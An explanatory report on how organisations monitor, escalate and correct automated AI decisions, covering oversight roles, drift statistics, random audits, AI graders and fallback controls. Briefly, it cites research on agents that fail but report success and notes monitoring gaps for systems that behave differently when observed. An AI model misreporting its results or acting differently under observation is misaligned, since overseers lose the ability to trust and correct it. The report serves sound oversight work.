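# Monitoring, escalation and human oversight of automated AI decisions in organisations

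## What does it mean to oversee an automated decision?

Human oversight of automated decisions means assigning people to monitor a computer system in use and to intervene when it would otherwise do harm. Monitoring here means continually measuring the system and comparing the results with what its owners expect. Insurers, banks, employers and shops now let such systems settle claims, grant loans, screen job applicants and issue refunds, often too fast for a person to read each case. Not all of these systems use artificial intelligence. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) checks how the EU's own institutions handle personal data, and its *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025) also covers software that follows rules a programmer wrote by hand.

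### Automated decisions, decision support and agents

An automated decision is a decision about a case that a computer system makes, or that a person merely confirms. An insurer's software makes one when it looks up a passenger's flight, finds that it was delayed and pays the claim. With decision support, a system recommends and a person formally decides. Baum and Laux (2026), in *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, describe a judge who weighs a computed risk that a prisoner will reoffend alongside the law and her own knowledge of the case before ruling on parole. An agent is an AI system that carries out a task through a series of actions, such as running commands or sending messages. If a sales manager asks one to rearrange a business trip, it might search the calendar, cancel a hotel room, book another and write to the client, with each action depending on what the previous one returned.

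Whether a system automates a decision or only supports it depends on how the person using it behaves, so an organisation cannot tell from the software alone. The EDPS argues that a process is in effect automated if the operator accepts an output mainly because the system produced it. Its example is a tool that Durham Constabulary, a police force in north-east England, introduced in 2017 to sort suspects into low, moderate and high risk of reoffending. Officers made the final decision on custody or rehabilitation but frequently followed the tool. This account is based on what observers noted and does not include a count of how often officers disagreed with the tool.

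Recruitment offers firmer evidence that organisations misjudge whether their decisions are automated. The Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), the UK's data protection regulator, gathered evidence from more than 30 employers between March 2025 and January 2026 for its report *Recruitment rewired*. Many of them were probably letting software alone decide at some stage of hiring. Most had thought their tools only supported decisions, according to a summary by the law firm DLA Piper, *UK ICO report on automated decision making in recruitment* (2026). The employers volunteered and the ICO did not audit them, so the finding does not show how common this is among employers in general.

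The usual terms for oversight are even harder to apply to AI agents. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) contrasts agents with earlier systems that produced a single prediction or risk score, which an overseer could check for correctness. An agent takes a series of intermediate actions faster than its user can meaningfully review them, and an early mistake can carry through the rest of the plan. A sales manager who asks an agent to rearrange a trip also has to grant or refuse permission for individual steps and foresee what problems each might cause. Testing before release cannot fully replace this supervision, because nobody can list every sequence of actions an agent might take.

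### In the loop, on the loop and afterwards

With a human in the loop, a person must act before each decision takes effect. With a human on the loop, the system acts by itself while a person watches and can step in. Baum and Laux think these spatial terms obscure more than they reveal. Writers have applied "in the loop" both to an annotator who labels training data and to a manager who could in theory override a hiring recommendation. Baum and Laux instead classify oversight by cause, asking what happens if the person does nothing. If a shop's refund system cannot pay until a supervisor signs, her inaction stops the refund, and she is a "gate". She remains a gate even if she never reads what she signs, because the process still requires her signature. If a safety operator follows warehouse robots on a dashboard and they keep moving goods unless he intervenes, he is a "switch".

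This test separates arrangements that look almost alike. At level 5 of Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens's 2000 scale of automation, a computer carries out its suggestion if a person approves. At level 6, it gives the person a limited time to veto. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux treat it as a change of kind. That seems right, because if the supervisor is away, a refund waits for approval at level 5 but goes out at level 6 once the time to veto has passed.

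People can also review decisions afterwards. A lender's staff might reread a sample of last week's refused loans. Baum and Laux treat this as a delayed version of being on the loop, because the reviewer changes how the system will treat later applicants but cannot stop the refusals already sent. The classification depends on whether the decision has taken effect, not on how many hours have passed. If the lender holds every refusal overnight and sends the letters only after someone has looked through the batch, the review still happens before the refusals take effect.

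The EDPS points out that with sampled review, harm may have happened before anyone looks, and applicants outside the sample get no check at all. The advantage is that reviewers do not have to work as fast as the system. For that reason, *What UI Design Can Do For "Good" Oversight Work* (2026) predicts that delayed oversight will become more common as systems grow more autonomous.

One person can hold several of these positions at once. Baum and Laux imagine a car that asks the driver to confirm each lane change, picks its own route unless the driver overrules it, and brakes in an emergency too fast for anyone to intervene. The driver is in the loop for lane changes and on the loop for the route. He can influence the braking only beforehand, and only if he can adjust its sensitivity. "Human in the loop" describes a person's relation to one decision, so a supplier who applies it to a whole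 product tells the buyer little.

Older usage adds to the confusion. In 2019 an EU expert group took "in the loop" to mean that a person *can* intervene in every decision cycle, which it thought was often neither possible nor desirable, and *Human Agency and Oversight* repeats the wording. Under the causal test, someone who is only able to intervene is on the loop. Practitioners tend to treat the two arrangements as stages of growing confidence in a system. Nearly all the interviewees in *Generative AI for trustworthy systems* (2026) described a human in the loop as today's default, and many expected a move to on the loop. One, speaking about the energy industry, hoped to "incrementally release the human" as trust in a system grows.

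Baum and Laux reserve the word "overseer" for someone with the preparation and position to monitor a process and intervene in it. A person in the loop does not necessarily meet this definition. A clerk who approves every item without judgment, for example, is only a component of the process. The same person could both take part in the process and oversee it, but she would then be checking something she helps to run. Where an organisation cannot avoid this, Baum and Laux recommend that someone independent examine the overall pattern of decisions.

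### The task layer and the oversight layer

*Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) offers a framework that can include such people. Baum and Laux are among its twenty authors, so agreement between the two papers is not independent confirmation. The framework defines human oversight as a deliberate activity that aims to reduce the risks of using an AI system for a specific task. One or more people monitor the system and intervene when their judgment, a fixed criterion or the law calls for it. Under this framework, oversight succeeds if it makes harm less likely and less severe, so a reviewer's presence alone does not count as success.

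One example is a system that scores job applicants from recorded video interviews. One module transcribes the answers. Another, which its developers trained on 1,000 earlier applicants, rates each candidate's fit from 0 to 100 percent. The transcripts are less accurate when the sound is poor, and less accurate still when the applicant's first language is not English. These errors can lower a suitable applicant's score.

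All of this belongs to the *task layer*, which consists of the job to be done, the AI system, its users and the rules of the organisation around them. Here the user is a hiring manager who decides whom to invite. The *oversight layer* surrounds the task layer and has matching parts: an oversight task (preventing wrong or discriminatory scores), tools such as a warning about bad audio, the overseers, and an organisation that gives them time and authority. Overseers monitor the task layer, assess the risk and decide whether to intervene. If they intervene, they monitor again to see what changed.

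Gaube and colleagues argue that the oversight layer usually needs at least three layers of its own. In the hiring example they look like this:

| Kind of oversight | Who does it | What they watch | What they can do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real-time | Hiring manager | One applicant's sound quality, transcription errors and accent | Ignore the score and assess the applicant independently |
| Systemic | Technician | Figures over time, such as shifts in the scores of different groups | Warn the others; stop the scoring module |
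| Compliance | Compliance officer | Reported problems that may amount to unfair treatment | Warn the others; stop the module; suggest a remedy |

The hiring manager belongs to both layers, as a user and as an overseer. She can set aside one garbled interview, but if the transcripts fail all morning she has to report it, because she has no power to stop the module. Organisations therefore need two escalation routes. *Case escalation* passes a single decision from the system to a person. *Incident escalation* passes a fault in the system to someone with authority to change or stop it. When the researchers wrote out the roles for this example, they noticed that two people had formal oversight duties and that each might leave a problem to the other.

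The framework also distinguishes three aims, each more demanding than the one before. *Handover* means a person takes over when the system fails or reaches the limit of its competence, for example when the software cannot interpret a recording. The hiring manager must understand the situation well enough to carry on. *Error detection* requires her to notice a wrong score, which may look like any other, and decide whether to override it. *Synergy* requires her to override the wrong scores and leave the right ones alone, ideally so that she and the system together do better than either would separately. It is the hardest aim because it also counts the damage a reviewer does by "correcting" a sound decision.

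Gaube and colleagues list conditions for effective monitoring and intervention. Monitoring fails if the sign of a problem never reaches the overseer, or if she does not notice it or misreads it. Intervention fails if she lacks the authority, skill or willingness to act, or if no workable action exists. This is a useful checklist, but the evidence for the framework as a whole is modest. The researchers filled in their own template for hiring, air traffic control, insulin delivery and medical diagnosis, and found that it revealed gaps. They did not measure whether organisations that use it prevent more harm.

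### Why some authors separate oversight from control

Gaube and colleagues use "oversight" to cover both watching a system and stopping it. A draft international standard, ISO/IEC's *Guidance for human oversight of AI systems* (2025), does the same, defining "human oversight" as "human control and monitoring". Manheim and Homewood (2025), in *Limits of Safe AI Deployment*, argue for separating control from oversight. In their usage, control acts before or during operation to prevent failures, as with a payment limit in the software or a person who can halt a payment. Oversight happens afterwards, or at the level of policy and governance, and aims to find failures, repair them and give managers a reason to avoid further ones.

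Manheim and Homewood borrow the distinction between control and oversight from research on company boards. Writers in that field had also used "control", "monitoring" and "oversight" interchangeably, until Cullen and Brennan proposed in 2017 that control includes the capacity to start, limit or end an action, whereas oversight means watching what others do. If a regulation demands "human oversight" of AI without defining it, nobody can properly design for it or test it, and a firm can present as its overseer an employee who sees failures but cannot stop them. Manheim and Homewood note that oversight meant to prevent harm needs control.

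A bank sometimes catches a fraudulent transfer in real time, and sometimes discovers the fraud later and reverses the transaction. Reversal works only if the bank finds the fraud in time and can undo the transfer at acceptable cost. Many other decisions can't be corrected this way. For example, an employer who discovers in June that its software wrongly rejected a candidate in March has probably filled the job.

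Oversight and control are harder to separate than their definitions suggest. Manheim and Homewood themselves allow for "active" oversight, in which a person watches in real time and triggers a control. They also discuss an automated production line with a quality inspector at the end. The inspector oversees production if she is treated as separate from the line, but if the two are treated as one system, she is a human in the loop whose rejections are a form of control. Manheim and Homewood accept that management chooses between these descriptions, but they say the firm should document the choice because it can affect how the firm runs the line.

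The wide sense of "oversight" is too well established to change, and the hiring manager who overrides a score would be exercising control under the stricter definition anyway. Two questions from the objection are still worth asking about any overseer: can this person detect a failure, and can they stop it or only report it?

### "Innovate, monitor and control"

Some organisations adopt AI early and count on watching and correcting it. "Innovate, monitor and control" is a descriptive label for that approach. It is not a standard term, and it has neither an agreed definition nor a known originator. Its three steps are these:

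1. *Innovate.* The organisation puts a system to real work before it knows all the system's faults.
2. *Monitor.* It measures what the system does and compares the result with what it expected. One method is a random audit, a full check of randomly chosen decisions that yields an estimate of the error rate.
3. *Control.* It corrects wrong decisions, changes or restricts the system, or withdraws it.

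"Control" is broader here than in Manheim and Homewood's usage because it includes repairs made after damage has occurred. It can address only the faults that monitoring reveals. The main alternative is to test the system first, then release it in stages, with a check before each increase in its share of cases. The better choice for an organisation depends largely on how much harm the system's errors do before someone finds them, and on whether anyone can undo that harm.

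### An insurer with 10,000 claims a day

A hypothetical insurer uses a system that decides 10,000 claims a day and gets 3% of them wrong. The 300 wrong decisions cause an average loss of €200 each, or €60,000 a day if nobody catches any of them.

The insurer employs twenty reviewers, who check the system's decisions and may override them. Each reviewer checks 80 cases in an eight-hour shift, or one every six minutes, at €6 per check. Together they make 1,600 checks a day for €9,600. To check every claim, the insurer would need 125 reviewers at €60,000 a day. The errors cost the same amount, so the insurer would break even only if the reviewers caught every mistake.

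The organisation has to choose which claims to check. Each day it uses 500 checks for a random audit and 1,100 for escalated claims. An escalated claim waits for a reviewer, who is in the loop for that claim. The audit covers decisions the system has already made. At an error rate of 3%, a random 500 claims contain about 15 wrong decisions on average, which is enough to give managers a rough idea of how the system is performing but far too few to reduce losses much. At least 8,400 decisions a day take effect and are never reviewed.

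The savings from the other 1,100 checks depend on how many of the 300 errors are among the escalated claims and how many of those the reviewers recognise in their six minutes. Together these determine the *catch rate*, the share of the system's errors that the checks stop. Each error caught saves €200 on average, so the whole review operation, including the audit, covers its cost once it stops 48 of the 300.

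## How does an organisation notice that a system has gone wrong?

The hypothetical insurer's reviewers never see most of the 10,000 claims its system decides each day. If the error rate rises, managers have to infer it from other signs. Some appear within seconds but reveal little about whether the decisions are right. Better evidence usually takes longer, and the best evidence, which is what happened to the people concerned, can take years or never arrive.

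### Service faults and changes in the cases

The fastest signal is a service fault, such as when the software stops responding, takes a minute instead of a second, or returns a blank. An automatic check can pick this up almost at once, but a system can also run smoothly while it decides wrongly. Zhang, Wang and Lei (2026), in *Catching One in Five*, describe an extreme case at their own company, whose AI agent takes orders for a Singapore coffee brand. In a set of 381 test conversations, the automatic check marked 121 as failures, every time because the agent had not answered. It passed another 144 in which the agent answered but an AI model noted a problem with the quality.

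Organisations can also compare incoming cases with those from an earlier period. The insurer might track the airlines involved, the amounts claimed and the share of forms with a missing arrival time. It can compute these figures the same day because it doesn't need to know which decisions were right. If blank arrival times jump from 1% to 40% overnight, a data supplier has probably changed its format.

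Drift is a change over time in the cases a system receives, or in how those cases relate to the right answer. Suppose a stormy winter triples the number of claims an insurer receives for cancelled flights. The system may still decide every claim correctly if it learned from enough cancellations. Then suppose a court rules that the insurer's policy covers delays caused by strikes. The claims look the same as they did last week, but the right answer to some of them has changed from no to yes. Monitoring the inputs would raise an alarm about the extra cancellation claims, which the system may be deciding correctly, and miss the effect of the court ruling.

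Systems built on language models can change in more places. *Sequential statistical inference for Large Language Models* (2026) lists the model, the documents it retrieves, its tools, user feedback and its refusal policy. The vendor may not tell the buyer about such a change. One inexpensive precaution is to run the same few hundred old claims through the system every night and look for decisions that have changed.

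### Changes in the decisions

The insurer can count refusals as quickly as it counts inputs. A common measure of how far such figures have moved is the population stability index. For each category, an analyst takes the new share minus the old share, multiplies it by the natural logarithm of the new share divided by the old, and adds up the results:

PSI = Σ (new share − old share) × ln(new share / old share)

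Suppose an insurer handles 10,000 claims a day and its refusals rise from 20% to 30%. It now refuses 1,000 more people a day, but the population stability index, which measures how much the mix of decisions has shifted, is only about 0.05, half the usual warning level of 0.1. The rise in refusals contributes 0.10 × ln(0.30/0.20), or about 0.041, and the fall in approvals from 80% to 70% contributes another 0.013. Refusals would have to reach about 34% to set off the warning.

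The index measures the distance between two distributions. It does not account for how many people the change affects, how much a wrong refusal harms them, or whether the change could be due to chance. With 10,000 independent claims a day, chance alone would typically move the refusal rate by about 0.4 percentage points, so a jump of ten points has some other cause. The insurer would do better to plot the refusal rate itself and set the warning level from its normal day-to-day variation.

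An overall figure can also hide a fault that affects only a few claimants. If refusals double from 20% to 40% for one airline that accounts for 2% of claims, the overall rate rises only to 20.4%. The index is about 0.2 for that airline but 0.0001 for all claims. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) reports the same problem in an experiment where quality fell in a single topic. A monitor that pooled all topics did not detect a mild fall at any of the three sampling rates tested, while one that followed each topic separately did.

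Even then, a change in the refusal rate does not prove that the system is wrong, because the storm may have brought in weaker claims. The rate can also stay steady while the system makes more mistakes, if wrong refusals and wrong payments increase together and cancel out in the total.

### Overrides and complaints

Reviewers provide the first signal that involves human judgment about individual cases. If they override more of the system's decisions than they did last month, they are disagreeing with it more often, though either could be at fault. *Scaling AI with Adaptive Governance* (Lanzolla, Pagani and Tucci, 2026) describes a bank whose risk team ran 100 existing client files through a lending model before launching it. Relationship managers compared the results with their own assessments, and the model team investigated each kind of disagreement to find out whether the model had discovered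 something real or merely learned quirks of its data. The bank continued these sample reviews after launch.

A hundred files are useful for understanding disagreements but too few to measure a low error rate. If 3% of decisions are wrong, a random sample of 100 will contain no errors about one time in twenty. Override rates at the insurer are also hard to generalise from, because reviewers mostly see escalated claims, which are not typical of the rest. A falling override rate may mean that the system has improved or that reviewers have stopped looking closely.

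Complaints can reveal faults that nobody thought to measure, but the people who complain don't represent everyone affected. A traveller whose insurer refused a valid claim may complain, but one who received €200 too much almost certainly won't. *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026) quotes a practitioner who expected that people would ignore pop-up surveys, or that only the unhappy would answer them. People also fail to report errors when reporting is a chore or they don't know that they can. A rise in complaints is therefore a good reason to investigate, but a lack of complaints is weak evidence that the system is working well.

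### What a random audit can detect

A random audit avoids this selection problem because every decision has the same chance of being checked. If the true error rate is 3%, the 500 decisions the insurer audits each day contain 15 errors on average, but the number varies by chance. The standard error of the measured error rate, which is the typical size of this variation, is √(0.03 × 0.97 / 500), or 0.76 percentage points.

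Managers might set the alarm three standard errors above 3%, at about 5.3%, which means 27 or more errors among the 500. Suppose the true rate now doubles to 6%. The average sample then contains 30 errors, but about a quarter of samples contain 26 or fewer by chance and don't trigger the alarm. The audit therefore has about a 75% chance of catching the doubling on the first day, and a better than 90% chance by the end of the second. Each day of delay adds another 300 errors, at a cost of €60,000.

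A smaller deterioration is harder to detect. If the rate rises to 4%, the alarm goes off on only about 7% of days, so managers would wait two weeks on average while the additional errors cost €20,000 a day. Pooling a week's audits gives 3,500 checks, which lowers the alarm level to about 3.9% under the same rule. A rise to 4% would then trigger the alarm in roughly 65% of weeks.

The other way to catch small changes is to lower the alarm level, at the price of more false alarms:

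| Alarm level above 3% | Sounds at | False alarms, with daily audits | Chance per day of catching 4% | Chance per day of catching 6% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 standard errors | 4.5% | About 11 a year | 28% | 92% |
| 3 standard errors | 5.3% | About 1 a year | 7% | 75% |
| 4 standard errors | 6.1% | About 1 in 18 years | 1% | 45% |

All of these figures assume that the auditors recognise every error. If they miss some, the audit will understate the error rate.

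Organisations sometimes try to make audits more efficient by using the system's own confidence. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (Choi, Kuai and colleagues, 2026) simulated this with a language model that answered 8,000 multiple-choice questions. The researchers grouped the answers by the model's stated confidence and checked a random sample from each group. With 200 checks, a plain random sample would typically have misestimated accuracy by about 2.8 percentage points. Grouping reduced this error slightly, to 2.5 points, when each sample was proportional to the size of its group, but raised it to 4.6 points when every group received the same number of checks.

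### The price of false alarms

The insurer will get more than one false alarm a year because it will watch more than one number. If it applies the rule of three standard errors to 100 unrelated figures, it can expect at least one false alarm on about one day in four. Someone has to investigate each alarm, and after several false ones they may be slower to act on a real one. Lanzolla and colleagues report that surveillance systems at the stock exchange operator Nasdaq generate hundreds of alerts per second, and that surges can overwhelm the teams who review them.

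Checking a system frequently raises the risk of false alarms, as does watching many figures. Li examined a common practice in which software repeats a standard statistical test whenever a new observation arrives, accepting a 5% risk of a false alarm each time. This practice raised a false alarm on 75% of data streams in which nothing had changed, because each repetition gave random variation another chance to cross the test's threshold.

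Li's alternative treats monitoring as a series of bets against the claim that nothing has changed. If the claim is true, the bets are fair or unfavourable, so the expected winnings do not grow. The probability that a starting stake of €1 ever reaches €20 is then at most one in twenty, however often anyone checks. A large win is therefore evidence of change. The method keeps the risk of a false alarm within a limit that managers must choose, and a stricter limit delays real alarms.

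### When the true outcome arrives late or never

The final test of many decisions is what happens afterwards. A lender may wait several years to find out whether a borrower repays, and the system goes on lending in the meantime. Rao and colleagues cite research that describes such true answers as "often delayed, costly, or entirely unavailable".

Errors are hardest to detect in refused cases, because the organisation often cannot see what would have happened had it approved them. Suppose a lender approves 8,000 of 10,000 applicants, and 95% of them repay. It never learns whether the other 2,000 would have repaid, so the share of good risks among all applicants could be anywhere from 76%, if none of them would have, to 96%, if all of them would have. The repayment records therefore cannot show whether the system is turning away good customers. The lender can narrow the range by granting loans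 to a small random share of the people it would normally refuse and accepting that some will default. An employer has the same difficulty with applicants it never hired. An insurer that covers flight delays can check its refusals, because airport records show whether a flight was late regardless of how the insurer decided the claim.

Even when the outcome of a decision becomes known, it may be a poor measure of the system, because the people who record it may have acted on the system's advice.

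### The Epic sepsis model

A sepsis model adopted by hundreds of US hospitals illustrates several of these problems. Sepsis is an extreme reaction to infection that damages the organs, and early treatment saves lives. Epic Systems, a major American supplier of health record software, released the model in 2018. It calculates a patient's risk of sepsis every 15 minutes.

In 2021 Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues published an independent test of the sepsis model, using data from the University of Michigan's hospital. They examined 38,455 hospital stays from December 2018 to October 2019, of which 2,552 involved sepsis. The model missed 1,709 of the sepsis cases, or 67%, although it raised alerts for 18% of all stays. Only 12% of the flagged stays involved sepsis, so staff had to evaluate about eight patients to find one with the condition. The model flagged 183 patients with sepsis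 who had not received antibiotics in time, just 7% of all sepsis cases.

Researchers often measure the performance of a model like Epic's by the probability that it gives a randomly chosen patient with the condition a higher score than one without it, where 50% is no better than guessing. Epic had reported 76% to 83%, but the Michigan team found 63%. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* attributes the gap to how Epic defined sepsis and its onset. Epic identified cases from billing codes and dated their onset to when a clinician intervened, for instance by ordering antibiotics. Singh objected that Epic had built a model to predict the sepsis that clinicians recognised, at the time they recognised it. Cases that clinicians missed could not count against the model, and alerts that came after treatment had begun were of little use to clinicians.

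Results from later tests elsewhere ranged from 47%, slightly worse than guessing, to 83%, according to *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that the model did worse in hospitals with more sepsis and more cancer patients. A hospital therefore could not rely on the vendor's figure, or another hospital's, to know how well the model worked on its own wards.

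Epic released a second version in 2022, which each hospital can tune to its own records. Wong, Currey and colleagues (2026), in *Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model*, tested it on 227,091 hospital visits at four health systems. It scored 82% to 92%, while the first version scored 65% to 84% there. False alerts remained a burden. To compare the sites, the researchers set the alert threshold at each one so that the model would catch 60% of sepsis cases, and 74% to 87% of the visits it flagged did not involve sepsis. More than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025, four years after the Michigan study.

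The alerts may still have influenced the outcomes that the new study used to assess them. The study counted an infection as suspected only if staff had ordered both a laboratory culture and antibiotics, so an alert that prompted a doctor to place those orders could help create the case that appeared to confirm it. Wong and colleagues found no significant change in the recorded rate of sepsis after the switch to the new version, which makes a large distortion less likely.

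### AI models that grade other models

Because full checks are expensive and outcomes take time to appear, many organisations now use a second AI model, a language model, to grade each of the first model's outputs against written criteria. Researchers call this "LLM-as-a-judge". The insurer could use it to grade its decisions on all 10,000 claims the day it makes them.

Some recent results on AI graders are encouraging. In *SLR-Eval* (2026), which tests AI agents on software design, a single AI grader agreed with a human reviewer on 89.9% of criteria, while two human reviewers agreed with each other on 89.6%. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 134 studies and compared rates of agreement with experts for 13 of them. The rates ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. They depended heavily on how agreement was measured. One grader agreed with at least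 one expert 83% of the time, but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time.

When a system is usually right, the useful measures of a grader are the share of wrong decisions it catches and the share of correct decisions it flags by mistake. Agreement is misleading because a grader that approved all of the insurer's claim decisions would be correct 97% of the time and catch no errors. *Beyond Case Law* (2026) reports enough detail to calculate both shares for answers to legal questions. Its grader caught about 97% of the answers that humans considered wrong, but also rejected 15% of those they considered right. At the insurer, a grader this strict would flag about 1,455 correct decisions and 291 wrong ones a day, but the reviewers only have time for 1,100.

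Other graders have missed most of the errors. In one batch of conversations with the coffee-ordering agent, human reviewers found nine recurring faults, and the automatic check had caught two of them. In a larger batch that included the first, it caught none of 23 defects. Zhang and colleagues found that the grading model had often flagged possible problems. In a set of 220 conversations, it wrote 114 notes about order confirmations or the contents of the cart. But the grading form had headings only for intent, brand voice and personalisation, and 113 of these notes went under brand voice. The check that could block a release also did not use the grades. This is one company's system, tested on generated conversations, and the numbers are small. But the fault was in the form and the missing link between the grades and the release check, which a better model would not have fixed.

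Simple tools can sometimes detect failures better than AI graders. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) looked for cases where an agent failed but reported success. When each method could flag only 5% of the runs on one benchmark, a small classifier based on word frequencies found 51% of these false successes, while the best AI grader found 6%.

Graders also tend to share the mistakes of the models they grade. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that graders overrated models weaker than themselves, especially those from the same provider, because a grader that makes the same mistake marks the wrong answer as correct. Buying a different or more expensive grader may not solve this. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) found that two kinds of grader made overlapping errors, and the overlap persisted with the vendors' higher-tier models.

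If an organisation knows how often its grader errs, it can correct the overall error rate, as *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) recommends. People first label a sample to measure the grader's catch rate and its rate of false flags. Then:

true error rate = (share flagged − false-flag rate) / (catch rate − false-flag rate)

Suppose the insurer's grader catches 60% of wrong decisions and flags 5% of correct ones. If 3% of claims are decided wrongly, the grader flags 6.65% of all claims, and the formula gives (0.0665 − 0.05) / 0.55, which is 3%. But if the false-flag rate has risen unnoticed to 6%, the same calculation gives 4.8%, and managers will think that errors have increased by more than half. A weaker grader makes the denominator smaller, so such mistakes distort the estimate more. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) also describes this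 problem.

People must label enough cases to estimate these rates, and that can take as much work as the grader saves. Choi and colleagues had eight models check one another's answers to multiple-choice questions, which made 56 pairings. The grader would have reduced the number of human labels needed to estimate accuracy, compared with a plain random audit, in only six pairings. None did so on a second test with images. The comparison covers only multiple-choice questions and estimating an error rate. A grader might still be useful for picking out individual claims for a person to read.

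The grader needs monitoring too. *PromptOps* (2026) uses the term "judge drift" for an unchanged grader whose scores match human policy less well as the cases or the policy change. The grader's vendor may also update it, so a falling score could mean that the product got worse or that the grader got stricter. To tell these apart, Li has the grader rescore a fixed set of human-labelled items at regular intervals. Because the items stay the same, a lasting shift in their scores suggests that the grader has changed. In all 60 of Li's test runs with an actual version change, the method detected the change and never attributed it to the product. *The Lifecycle of LLM-as-a-Judge for Large-Scale Recommendation Explanations* (2026) describes a similar routine in a working system. People label about 300 fresh examples every week, and the team retunes the grader when its agreement with those labels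 falls, keeping the previous version for rollback.

### What practitioners say is missing

Rao and colleagues wrote their report, numbered NIST AI 800-4, for the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the US government's standards agency, which published it in March 2026. Its Center for AI Standards and Innovation held three workshops in April and May 2025. They drew 33 federal staff, 26 outside experts and 157 participants from a larger consortium. Staff also reviewed 87 papers, and two reviewers sorted the workshop statements by theme. The result is six categories of monitoring, each with its own difficulties:

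| Category | Question | Examples of what is missing or difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Reliable right answers; agreed baselines and alarm levels; detecting drift |
| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Research on how people and systems influence each other |
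| Security | Is it secure against attack and misuse? | Detecting systems that behave differently under observation |
| Compliance | Does it follow laws and other rules? | Keeping up with complex rules; tracking breaches of terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does it promote human flourishing? | Measures of benefit; records of harm spread thinly over many people |

Most of the signals an insurer or lender would use fall under the first two categories. *AI Application Operations* (Jönsson, Tiger and colleagues, 2026) likewise cites a review that found most monitoring concentrates on technical measures such as response time, accuracy and drift, with much less attention to fairness, privacy and business effects.

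Some difficulties are common to all six categories. Practitioners told Rao and colleagues that they lacked trusted standards for monitoring methods and had too little information from the companies that supply their models. They also mentioned cost, a shortage of qualified staff and competitive pressure to move fast. One participant complained that it was unclear what the plan was once someone had found an anomaly. The report catalogues what participants and papers reported and does not test any monitoring method, so it does not show which of these problems cause the most harm.

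## Which faults can be corrected automatically?

Software can safely correct a fault by itself if it can reliably detect the fault and return to a harmless state. A data service that doesn't respond usually meets both conditions, but a rise in refused claims usually doesn't, because the refusals may be correct. Many automatic responses only limit the damage until a person finds the cause.

### From a notification to a full stop

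The hypothetical insurer could set up seven responses in advance, listed here roughly by how much they interfere with its claims system:

| Response | What triggers it | State it leaves behind | Who is told |
|---|---|---|---|
| Notification | Refusals leave their normal range | The system runs unchanged | Analyst on duty |
| Retry | A data service does not answer | The claim goes ahead, or stays undecided after the last attempt | Nobody, unless every attempt fails |
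| Fallback to a simpler rule | The model gives no usable answer | The rule settles easy claims; the rest wait | Technical team and reviewers |
| Limit on amounts or rates | A payment, or an hour's total, exceeds a ceiling | Payments above the ceiling wait | Finance manager |
| Circuit breaker | 20 of the last 100 claims fail | The faulty part receives no claims except occasional tests | Engineer on call |
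| Rollback | Results worsen after a new release | The earlier version decides new claims | Engineer on call and claims manager |
| Full stop | Losses mount and nobody knows why | Every claim waits | Senior management and all claims staff |

The usefulness of a notification depends on the response to it. If an alert arrives at midnight and nobody reads it until 8 a.m., a system that runs around the clock decides another 3,300 claims in the meantime.

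Software can often correct a temporary fault by retrying. For example, if a request for a flight record gets no answer, the software waits a second and tries again. It doubles the wait after each failure, to avoid overloading the service, and gives up after five attempts. Retrying a payment needs more care, because the bank may have paid the traveller even though its confirmation never arrived. A second request would then pay her twice, unless each payment carries a unique number that lets the bank recognise a repeat. Retrying rarely corrects a wrong decision, because the same system will probably make the same mistake again.

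If the model stops responding, the insurer can fall back on a simple rule, such as paying any claim under €300 when airport records show a delay of at least three hours and sending everything else to reviewers. Suppose this settles 6,000 of the day's 10,000 claims. The reviewers can check only 1,600 of the other 4,000, so the backlog grows by 2,400 a day even if they drop all their other work. A fallback can also start while the model is still responding. Jönsson and colleagues suggest that if safety depends on people handling the difficult cases, the model should be able to return "I don't know" when incoming cases no longer resemble its training data.

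A limit works even when nobody knows whether a particular decision is right. A €1,000 limit on single payments would not stop a wrong payment of €200, but a limit on the hourly total would stop thousands of such payments.

A circuit breaker counts recent faults and cuts off the faulty part when there are too many. After ten minutes, it lets through five test claims. If all five succeed, normal service resumes, and if any fails, the wait starts again.

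The insurer can roll back by sending new claims to an earlier version that it has kept ready. This works only if the earlier version can still read current data and its rules still apply. Stopping the system entirely avoids that problem but leaves every customer waiting.

Herrmann (2026), in *Intervenability as a Design Requirement for Autonomy and Oversight within Human-Centered AI*, distinguishes temporary interventions from emergency stops. For example, a driver might pause a self-parking car while small children walk past, and the car then finishes parking. Herrmann wants users to see clearly whether the system has resumed. The insurer's staff likewise need to see whether a fallback rule is in use, because they could otherwise mistake its results for the model's.

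### Conditions for acting without a person

Automatic correction needs a reliable signal, a known safe state, an effect that someone can reverse and a limit on repeated corrections.

How reliable the signal must be depends on the cost of acting on a false alarm. The alternative to automatic correction is usually a person who acts later, so the benefit is only the harm avoided in the meantime. If the insurer's error rate doubles, the extra errors cost €2,500 an hour. Suppose an engineer would take two hours to respond, and a needless rollback costs €2,000 in staff time and lost improvements. If *p* is the probability that the alarm is real, an automatic rollback is worthwhile when:

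p × €5,000 > (1 − p) × €2,000

This holds when *p* is above about 29%. If an engineer could respond in 12 minutes, the rollback would save only €500, so *p* would have to exceed 80%. A well-staffed organisation therefore has less reason to automate a doubtful correction.

New systems often give poor signals. Herrmann's example is predictive maintenance, in which software uses sensor readings to order repairs before a machine breaks down. Such systems often raise false alarms at first, so he wants a person to check whether a pump, for example, is really likely to fail before the repair process starts.

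The safe state depends on the task. An insurer can stop paying claims for an hour without much harm, but an insulin pump that stops may endanger the patient. The correction should also be easy to undo. An insurer that holds back a refusal letter by mistake can send it the next day, but it may never recover the money if it automatically pays 1,000 doubtful claims.

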